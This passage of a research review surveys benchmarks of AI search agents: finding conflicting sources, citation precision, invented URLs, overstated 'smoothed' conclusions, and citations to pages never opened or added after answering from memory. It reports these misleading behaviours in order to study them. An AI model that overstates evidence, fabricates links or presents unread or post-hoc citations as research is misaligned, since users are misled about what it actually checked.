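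Each model received five of the pages and the correct number of groups. It had to sort the pages into groups, state each group's answer and list the reasons. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Grouping | Answers found | Reasons found | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 71% |
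| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 49% |
| Humans (150 questions) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 100% |

These scores probably understate the models' comprehension. A grouping scored zero if it put a page in two groups or left one out, as 24 per cent of GPT-4.1's groupings did. GPT-4.1's average over its valid groupings is 0.466 / 0.763 = 0.61, much closer to the human score, although those questions may have been easier. The scores for answers and reasons depend on matching keywords, which can miss a correct paraphrase. This is probably why even the humans scored low. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

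GPT-4.1's score for finding answers fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four. This matters for agents that present "both sides", because real debates often have more than two positions, and an agent that finds only two of them makes the debate look simpler than it is.

### Searching further

An agent can search further only if it notices that it should. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web*, using small artificial internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. GPT-5 wrote the articles about invented laws, organisations and events, and the researchers removed questions that it could answer from memory. They ran each of the 587 remaining questions with ordinary search results, and again with one false article at the top of the first results list. They changed nothing else, so the agent could still find all the true articles.

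One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. Four independent articles put it at $2.5 million. The false article put it at $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called the true figure a common mistake.

| | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

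(Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.)

The agents hardly reacted to the contradiction. GPT-5 used its tools 6.45 times per question with ordinary results and 6.61 times with the false article, far below its limit in both cases. The models' stated confidence also stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply. In the penalty example, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence.

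More searching would not have fixed every failure. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones that contradicted the false figure, and still gave the false figure.

People did far better with the same tools, answering 98 per cent of a sample of 50 questions correctly with ordinary results and 93 per cent with the false article. This shows the task is possible, but their scores may be slightly inflated, because they answered each question in both conditions and may have remembered some answers. Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only as the first result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its persuasive text. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, and later models may do better.

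An agent may also miss a disagreement because of what it searches for, since a query built on a guess tends to return pages that agree with the guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced whether the key information in each query first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's own reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, an existing set of hard search questions, more than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share passed 60 per cent in later rounds.

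Searching for a guess is reasonable if the agent also uses what it finds, but the agents often didn't. After retrieving evidence that supported the correct answer, they used it less than a third of the time: 32.2 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5 for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8 for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7 for GLM-5.1. Evidence counted as used only if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds, so the measure would miss later use.

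In another test, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer. The models then answered an average of 6.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 26.1 per cent from memory, without a search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure to hold on to a good answer. But an agent that drops a remembered answer because it can't find any page that supports it may be acting sensibly, and these scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals to answer.

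### Withholding judgement

To find out which agents refuse to answer when their evidence is bad, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search engine with a language model. Whenever an agent searched, Gemma-4-31B wrote one new document for it. The researchers controlled three properties separately:

- **Trustworthiness** is whether the document looks credible. An untrustworthy one had the address of a known misleading website and a sensational style, but its content could still be true.
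- **Relevance** is whether it addresses the agent's query.
- **Factuality** is whether its claims are true. False documents contained severe errors, such as calling Debussy a Baroque composer.

The researchers set one property at a time to 0, 50 or 100 per cent and kept the other two at 100. Each of the 12 systems answered 400 questions in each condition, with a limit of 100 searches. The table gives the percentage of questions that four of the systems answered wrongly when all the documents were good and when they all had one fault.

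| | Good | Untrustworthy in appearance | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 15.0 | 15.5 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| SpiqaDR (3 billion parameters) | 30.5 | 29.8 | 52.2 | 79.8 |
| Search-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 79.2 | 89.5 |

Search-R1 almost never declined to answer, whatever it read. When given false documents, GPT-5-mini at low effort declined 45 per cent of the time. At high effort it rarely declined but kept searching, and in 63.5 per cent of runs it reached the limit without an answer. Even when every document was good, it reached the limit without an answer in 32 per cent of runs, a poor result for a user who needed one.

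SpiqaDR declined to answer 38 per cent of the time when given irrelevant documents, but only 15 per cent of the time when given false ones. False documents are harder to recognise than irrelevant ones because they are on the right subject and appear to answer the question.

Most of the small search-trained models also did not react to a document's appearance. This did no harm here because the sensational documents were otherwise true, but on the real web a disreputable address is a reason to check the content. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini did react to appearance, and more often named a particular source in their next queries.

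The condition in which half of the documents were false is the closest to an ordinary disagreement. The false documents didn't agree with each other, so an agent could find the truth by searching several times and looking for the account that stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 81 to 68 per cent for GPT-5-mini at medium effort, and from 80 to 51 per cent for Search-R1.

Accuracy alone would rank an agent that declines no higher than one that gives a false answer. Rousseau and colleagues therefore score each run as follows:

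- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − t × r × f for declining or reaching the search limit
- 0 for a wrong or malformed answer

Here t, r and f are the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. If all the documents were trustworthy and relevant but half were false, declining to answer scores 1 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Averaged over the three kinds of entirely bad documents, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 and Search-R1 scored 0.37. With good documents, GPT-5-mini scored 0.63 and Search-R1 scored 0.80. Under this formula, an agent that searches until it runs out of attempts scores the same as one that says early on that it doesn't know, although the second is more useful.

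Some of GPT-5-mini's resistance to false documents came from already knowing the answer. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia, and the model answered 61 to 69 per cent of those correctly with no documents. It answered at most 2 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions that way, and Rousseau and colleagues conclude that models can't answer those from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that six larger models could answer 20 to 45 per cent of them. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models, and *LiveBrowseComp* counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right.

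### When a report hides the disagreement

An agent can cite all the conflicting evidence it finds and still write a conclusion that hides the conflict. Suppose four studies measured the effect of parking charges on traffic. Traffic fell in the three city-centre studies but not in the one suburban study. The conclusion "Parking charges reduce traffic" would be broader than this evidence, but a check of the individual citations could miss the problem because some of the sources support the claim.

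Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from combined evidence, has some support in that evidence, and is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They measure it in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, together with any qualifications.
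2. In the support pass, it reads every document the report cites and collects evidence for each conclusion. In the sceptic pass, it reads them again for evidence that contradicts, limits or qualifies the conclusion.
3. It lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as the size of the effect or the kind of area.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
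5. A judging model, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Charges reduced traffic in three city centres but not in a suburb" |
| 2 | Add a caveat | A minor exception is missing |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison | "Charges reduce traffic", when the evidence is mostly from city centres |
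| 4 | Narrow the conclusion sharply or call the evidence mixed | The same claim, when half of the studies found no effect |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The same claim, when the studies never measured traffic |

The researchers call a claim materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or 5. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of claims across the four sets.

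| | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7–31.6 | 1.9–4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8–27.4 | 1.2–2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0 | 2.7–8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5 | 5.4–9.1 |
| QUEST (open, 35 billion parameters) | 55.2–73.0 | 11.6–23.0 |
| DR Tulu (open, 8 billion parameters) | 58.8–68.5 | 7.1–13.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4 | 22.5–35.4 |

The order of the systems is more certain than the distances between them. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and the judging model came within one point of the first person's score 93 per cent of the time. But that person agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's decisions to mark a claim as materially smoothed. The person's average scores were also closer together, at 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with the judge's 1.71 and 3.04. The method checks only the documents a report cites,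 so an agent could also lower its score by leaving out sources that disagree with it.

Some smoothed claims combined separate findings into an untested conclusion. Others dropped the conditions under which a result held, or used words such as "definitively proves". Singha Roy and colleagues saw more smoothing when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because answering such a question seems to require picking one.

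Giving a model the full text of the documents it cites and instructing it to match its claims to the evidence can reduce smoothing. The researchers did this when they had Luna and Sonnet 5 write reports again on one of the question sets. The models had originally opened few of the documents they cited, and a model cannot include qualifications it has not seen. Materially smoothed claims fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. The instructions alone lowered the share only to 26 per cent for Luna and 44 per cent for Sonnet 5, and the documents alone to 23 and 51 per cent.

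### Do users just want an answer?

A resident whose guests arrive in an hour doesn't want a long discussion of conflicting sources, and an agent that doubts everything is little more useful than a list of links. Doubt can also mislead. Yuan and colleagues warn that software that sorts pages by viewpoint could present a settled scientific question as a balanced debate.

But the most likely answer is not always the best one to act on. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that permits are free, and a car without a valid permit gets a £35 fine. If the agent answers only "free" and the resident relies on it, her expected loss is 0.2 × £35 = £7. A £3 permit would cost less than half as much, and ringing the council would cost nothing. She can weigh these options only if she knows that the sources disagree. The agent can't weigh them for her, because it doesn't know what a mistake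 would cost her.

Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that a report can be candid and still give the user a clear conclusion. They report that the less smoothed reports mostly kept their central message and added the missing limits, but were 30 to 40 per cent longer. But in their own example, the advice changed. The original report advised against permanently freezing parts of a neural network to protect what it has learned, while the revised one listed freezing as an option. A reader who followed the original would have ruled out a method that the evidence supported.

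For simple questions, the agent can explain the disagreement in one sentence, such as "Visitor permits have cost £3 a day since 1 April 2026, although the city's own page still lists them as free." The resident gets her answer first, and she won't be confused when she finds the old page. The agent could leave out a typing error on an obscure website, because knowing about it wouldn't change what she does.

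## Whether the cited page supports the claim

An agent can find good sources and judge them well, then cite them badly. Suppose it writes "Visitor permits cost £3 a day" and adds a link. When people ask whether that citation is accurate, they may have any of four questions in mind:

| Question | How the parking answer could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | The link leads to an address that the city has never used |
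| Is it on the topic? | The link leads to the city's page about bus fares |
| Does it support the specific claim? | The page is about visitor permits but gives no price |
| Is the claim true? | The page says £3, but the price rose last week |

The resident can answer the top two questions by clicking the link. To find out whether the page supports the claim, she has to read it, and to find out whether the claim is true, she may need all the source criticism described so far. Truth is independent of the other three because a claim can be true even if its link is broken, or false even if the cited page fully supports it. *DREAM* (2026), which compares benchmarks for research agents, therefore treats factual correctness as separate from citation support.

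### Addresses that never existed

Language models can invent plausible web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports how often this happened when ten models and deep research agents answered 100 research questions. (Deep research agents are search agents that run many searches and write a long report.) The researchers requested the cited addresses and, when one failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later gone offline. If it had none, they counted the address as invented. The table gives the percentages for five of the ten.

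| | Address failed | No archived copy either |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9 | 4.8 |

Most of the broken URLs from OpenAI's research agent had once worked, which suggests that it took them from an old search index. None of GPT-4o's broken URLs had an archived copy, so it probably made them up. A fresher index would help only with pages that have gone offline, so invented URLs need a different remedy.

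The rates of invention that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds could also be too high, because a real page that the archive missed would count as invented. All ten systems are from 2024 or 2025. In a second test, with 2,177 questions written by experts, the rate of failed addresses varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it ranged from 4.0 per cent in mathematics to 17.4 per cent in healthcare.

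This fault is fairly easy to correct. The researchers wrote a small program, urlhealth, that requests an address, checks the archive if the page is missing, and labels the address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let three models use it to revise their citations while answering 435 of the expert questions. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8 per cent of the addresses in GPT-5.1's final answers were probably invented, so its true failure rate may be somewhat higher. GPT-5-nano used the program too, but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of its final citations didn't work.

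The program checks only the address. A model that learns that its link is dead could replace it with any live page about parking.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with two metrics from the ALCE benchmark (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) and a study of generative search engines (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023).

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

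citation recall = claims that their citations support / all claims that need a citation

Suppose the resident's agent makes five claims, all of which need a citation:

| Claim | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor permits cost £3 a day | Council minutes, blog post | Yes, both |
| The charge began on 1 April 2026 | Council minutes | Yes |
| Wardens patrol until 8 p.m. | Newspaper report | No, it says 6 p.m. |
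| A household can buy 50 permits a year | None | – |
| Permits are valid in every zone | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75 per cent. Only two of the five claims have support, so recall is 40 per cent. The agent could raise its precision to 100 per cent by deleting the link to the newspaper, but the resident would be no better informed and recall would stay at 40 per cent. Precision alone doesn't count the claims that the agent left without a source.

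*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports an early finding by Liu and colleagues that only 51.5 per cent of cited statements were fully supported.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Newer models nearly always link to a real page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't contain the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links in the text. A program then split the report into sentences, matched them to links, fetched the pages and recorded whether each link worked. A language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test for seven of the models.

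| | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94 per cent for working links and above 80 per cent for relevance, but only 39 to 77 per cent for whether the cited page supported the claim. Three open models did worse, and produced a report with usable citations for only 17 to 40 per cent of questions. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

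The researchers also varied the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) for two of the models. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at every depth. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models confuse their sources. That may be right, but they don't report how many citations each figure is based on, and 78.6 and 80.0 per cent could come from as few as 14 and five citations respectively. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main comparison (47.7 per cent) than at any limit above two calls, so the choice of questions or settings evidently affects the score too. The steady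 fall for Claude Opus 4.6 is more convincing than the size of GPT-5.4's last drop.

Several features of the method could make support look rarer than it is. The program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so one link can fail several times for sentences that the model never meant it to cover. The support judge also marks uncertain cases as failures. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The researchers mention this limit only for relevance, but if it also applied to the support judge, that judge would have failed correct citations to anything further down the page.

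The researchers checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, which is few for thousands of citations. The success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 questions, so each model probably answered only 30. All the researchers work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which has no model in the comparison. The gap between relevance and support is wide enough that some of these faults would not eliminate it, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

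### Why benchmarks report such different scores

An older benchmark gave much more favourable results. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 90 per cent of the citations from Perplexity Deep Research supported their statements, compared with 84 per cent for Grok Deeper Search, 81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 78 for OpenAI Deep Research. Researchers still use this measure, including in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

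Both studies measure precision, and Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from Du and colleagues' benchmark, but the studies pair sentences with links differently. Du and colleagues had a language model extract each statement with its link, then kept only one when several statements repeated the same fact from the same page. For example, a passage might read "You need the car's registration number. Permits cost £3 a day", with a link to the minutes at the end. If the minutes give only the price, Onweller and colleagues would record one success and one failure, while Du and colleagues might extract only the price and record a success. The models also differ, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap in precision comes from the method.

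Within *DeepResearch Bench*, citation precision also varied far more among ordinary models with a search tool than among the research agents. Among the ordinary models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 94 per cent and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro 39 per cent. Gemini's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report and Grok's about eight, although their precision was nearly the same.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, scores citation quality by whether a report cites suitable primary documents, rather than whether the cited pages support its claims. Scores range from 42 to 65 per cent. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks, and about five per task concern citation quality. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the weight a report earns divided by the most it could earn. An agent that cites only the blog post, and reports it correctly, would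 score 100 per cent for precision but zero here if the experts had asked for the council's minutes. Perplexity Deep Research scored 90 per cent in the earlier benchmark and, with newer models, 62.5 to 64.6 per cent in this one, but the lower scores don't show that it got worse, because the two benchmarks measure different things.

Perplexity's own product came first in *DRACO*, which calls for some caution. But the company chose tasks on which users had been dissatisfied with its answers, and had experts revise any set of criteria on which its product scored above 90 per cent, both of which should have put its product at a disadvantage. The choice of judge matters more for anyone quoting a score. The best system scored 70.5 per cent overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4 per cent with GPT-5.2, although the top four systems kept their order.

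### Where a team of agents loses the source

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied where errors enter by comparing each agent's sentences with the material that this agent had received. They distinguish four errors:

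- **Hallucination.** The agent writes that permits cost £3, but nothing it received says so.
- **Reliance on uncited input.** The price was in a note, but the note gave no source.
- **Uncited output.** The note cited the council's minutes, and the agent dropped the citation.
- **Insufficient citations.** The agent took the price from the minutes and the patrol hours from a newspaper, but cites only the minutes.

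They applied this to three open-source systems on 20 research questions, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Its verdict matched that of human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agents made mistakes at very different rates:

| Output | Sentences or excerpts with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% |
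| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% |

Summarising one page at a time was also fairly safe in the other two systems, with error rates of 0.9 per cent in MS-Agent and 14.9 per cent in TrajectoryKit. Mistakes became common when an agent merged several pages. Part of the difference may come from the models, because AI-Q's researcher agents run on a small open model and its orchestrator runs on a much stronger one.

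However, when Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports to their origin, they attributed 84.7 per cent to the orchestrator. The share is high partly because many faulty notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first agent with an error. If a researcher invents a price and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, 95 per cent were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attached to a page that doesn't contain it.

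Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the notes, and the other added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 per cent to about 70 with either change, and precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 with the excerpts and 91.0 with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gain in recall is uncertain. Before either change, AI-Q would have looked good on a benchmark of precision, even though more than a third of the sentences that needed support didn't have it.

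### A faithful citation of an unsuitable page

Some agents report their sources correctly but choose poor ones. To measure both accuracy and choice of sources, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from five companies. They graded the 761,495 citations whose pages they could fetch. A judging model, gpt-4o-mini, scored how faithfully each sentence reflected the page it cited and sorted the pages by type, such as official institution or blog. The researchers then used a table checked by specialists to look up how suitable each type was for the subject.

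In 30.6 per cent of the citations, the sentence misrepresented the cited page or had no basis in it. In 27.1 per cent, the page was an unsuitable source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Models that largely avoided one fault did not always avoid the other. GPT-5 misreported 42.3 per cent of its citations but chose unsuitable pages only 8.0 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku misreported 12.3 per cent and chose unsuitable pages 30.1 per cent of the time. In one example, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion from different sources. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support what the models wrote.

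Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithful reporting and suitable sources. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because models from the same company behaved so similarly that the ten models amount to little more than five independent cases. One comparison also contradicts it: Perplexity's reasoning model misreported 18.0 per cent of its citations and its ordinary model 34.1 per cent, though the two chose almost equally suitable sources. The suitability score is also a fixed ranking by source type, so it gives a hospital consultant's blog the same mark as a supplement seller's.

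Even a low error rate per citation can leave most long answers with at least one error. Claude Sonnet misreported the cited page in 13.1 per cent of its citations and averaged 12.7 citations per answer. At least one such error appeared in 62.9 per cent of its answers. If errors were independent and every answer had 12.7 citations, the figure would be about 83 per cent (1 − 0.869^12.7). The actual figure is lower, presumably because errors cluster in some answers and the number of citations varies.

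### Journalists check answers about the news

Automatic judges compare a sentence with a page and may not notice that the page is a joke, but people who know the sources can. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. They used the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025 and asked each assistant to use their broadcaster's reporting where possible. Among other things, they judged whether the source an assistant gave supported its claims.

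| | Significant problem with sources | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Problems with sources affected 31 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent for problems with accuracy. The 31 per cent includes answers with no source as well as those with the wrong one, so it is not a measure of citation precision.

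When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Gemini presented the programme, which was satire, as news and altered a quotation from it. It also relied on a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so the reader could not trace the claim to its origin. A judge given only the linked video would have detected that the link was wrong, but would not have detected that the programme was satire.

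The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The questions also asked for one organisation's reporting, which may have made them harder than ordinary questions. But the BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent in this one. Advanced Television's July 2026 article *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quotes the 2025 figures and mentions no later round. Those figures are not current error rates, because the companies have since replaced the assistants tested.

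### What support leaves open

Suppose the agent answers "Visitor permits are free" and links to the city's own page. The page exists, is about visitor permits, and says they are free, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent, even though the answer has been wrong since 1 April. An answer of £30 that cited the clerk's page would get the same scores. "Fact Check", the test of support used by Onweller and colleagues, would pass both answers because it compares the claim only with the cited page.

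Links to five copies of one news agency story would also all count as support. A checker would have to look beyond the cited page to catch these errors. A supporting page also doesn't show that the model used it, since the model may have written the sentence from memory and found the link afterwards.

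## Which sources the agent actually consulted

An agent may link to the council's minutes without having read them. It may have seen only two lines of them in a list of search results, or remembered the price from its training and picked a link that seemed to fit. The answer could look the same as if the agent had read the minutes, and the resident will probably assume from the link that it did.

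### From listed to cited

The table separates six things that can happen to a page. Here, a model has "read" a passage if the text entered its input.

| Step | What happened | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The search tool returned the page's title and address | The log of search results |
| Seen as an excerpt | A few lines of the page entered the model's input | The same log, if it keeps the text |
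| Opened | The agent fetched the page | The log of page visits |
| Read in the relevant part | The passage about the claim entered the model's input | The text that the tool returned |
| Relied on | The passage influenced the answer | An experiment that changes the passage |
| Cited | The answer links to the page | The answer |

The resident sees only the citation, but an agent can cite a page that it saw in a list and never opened, or rely on a page without citing it.

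Whether an excerpt is enough depends on the question. Walters and colleagues checked what search excerpts contained about facts that had recently changed. For company finances, the excerpts gave the current value for 45 of 50 facts. For drug labels, they contained the new wording for only 5 of 62. An agent that answers from excerpts may therefore do well on questions about revenue, but on questions about drug labels it is mostly relying on memory or guessing.

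An agent can open a page without reading the relevant part. The tool in that study returned at most 40,000 characters at a time, or roughly 7,000 words. If the minutes of a long meeting record the parking vote near the end, an agent that stops after the first batch of text will miss it.

A model can also read the right passage and not use it. When Walters and colleagues put athletes' current Wikipedia pages straight into the prompt, the small model qwen3-8b still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases. In a related test, the researchers estimated from the model's internal activations which club it favoured at each stage of its processing. When it failed, the new club was ahead for a while, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The page had influenced the model without changing its answer. (These readings describe the failure and don't establish its cause.)

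### Why scholars disclose what they haven't read

Scholars have a rule for citing works they have only read about. In American Psychological Association (APA) style, a student who can't find a study but has read about it in a later article writes "as cited in" and names the article. According to Himmelfarb Library's *Secondary Sources*, a guide to this style, the phrase shows that the writer has not read the original, and only the article goes in the list of references. The APA's manual, which Wade quotes on a university library's help page, advises writers to find the original, read it and cite it directly if they can.

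Walden Writing Center's *APA How-To* (2018) explains that a writer who needlessly cites a source secondhand asks readers to "trust an unknown intermediary". If a student cites a study she knows only from a later article, she repeats any mistake the article made in reporting it. If she discloses the article, readers know it could be the source of a mistake and can check the original study.

Readers get no such warning from a list of links. Suppose the agent reads a newspaper report of the council's vote but links to the minutes, which it hasn't opened. The minutes are the better source, and they probably support the price. But the resident will think the agent checked them, when it read only the newspaper report. If the reporter got the starting date wrong, the agent will attribute the wrong date to the council. The agent could disclose its source, as the scholar did, by writing "The council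 set the charge at £3, according to the local newspaper" and linking to the newspaper.

An agent that has seen only an excerpt of the minutes is in a better position, because the words do come from the minutes, but they may still mislead without the surrounding text. Hirsch and colleagues use a separate error label, "snippet missing context", for excerpts that the full document doesn't support.

A list of links also leaves out the pages the agent found and rejected. A resident who sees only a link to the minutes can't tell whether the agent judged the city's page out of date or never found it.

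### How many cited pages the agents opened

In their study of overstated conclusions, Singha Roy and colleagues also counted how many links in each system's reports the agent had opened. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of opened links across four sets of research questions.

| | Cited links opened |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% |
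| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% |
| QUEST (open, 35 billion parameters) | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu (open, 8 billion parameters) | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not available |

On the largest set, Luna cited 496 links in 65 reports and opened 95 of them. Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 links and opened 34. Sonnet 5 opened a smaller share partly because it cited about three times as many links, but it also opened fewer in total. Luna had 45 reports in which it opened none of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 had 44.

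The Claude models fetched fewer full pages than the GPT models, but they didn't necessarily read less. The researchers could see the excerpts that Luna's search tool returned, which had a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. But Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of each page reached the model. A Claude model may have read a good part of a page that counts as unopened.

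QUEST's high share, by contrast, overstates how much it read. QUEST opens many of the pages it cites but never receives their full text. A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads each page QUEST visits and passes on selected evidence and a short summary.

The search tool may affect these habits as much as the model does. When Walters and colleagues gave Luna short factual questions, it answered without opening any page 53.6 per cent of the time with OpenAI's own search tool and 9.9 per cent of the time with a simpler tool they supplied. Across the seven configurations they tested with the simpler tool, the cited page contradicted 6.4 per cent of the answers based on excerpts alone, and 2.3 per cent of the answers that cited a page the agent had opened.

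### Citations added to remembered answers

Even a count of opened pages can't show whether a page affected the answer. Researchers call a citation faithful if the cited page supports the claim and influenced what the model wrote. They call it post-rationalised if the page supports the claim but the model answered from memory and added the citation afterwards.

People also look up sources for things they already know. A lawyer who knows a rule by heart may look up the statute only to cite it, which is fine if the statute matches her memory. The resident can likewise still use a post-rationalised link to check the price. But the search results may have had no chance of changing the agent's answer. If it remembers that permits are free, it can look through the results for a page that agrees, find the city's outdated one and cite it. The citation then looks like the result of research, although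 the agent would have given the same answer even if most of the pages contradicted it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when they have documents in front of them. Their method, counterfactual substitution, would work like this on the parking question:

1. Find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, such as £3.
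2. Replace it throughout the passages with a false value, such as £7.
3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the new answer is £7, the model used the passages. If it is still £3, the model answered from memory. If it is neither, discard the case.

The researchers also excluded cases in which the value appeared in the question, because the model could have copied it from there. They then calculated

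share from memory = answers with the original value / answers with either value

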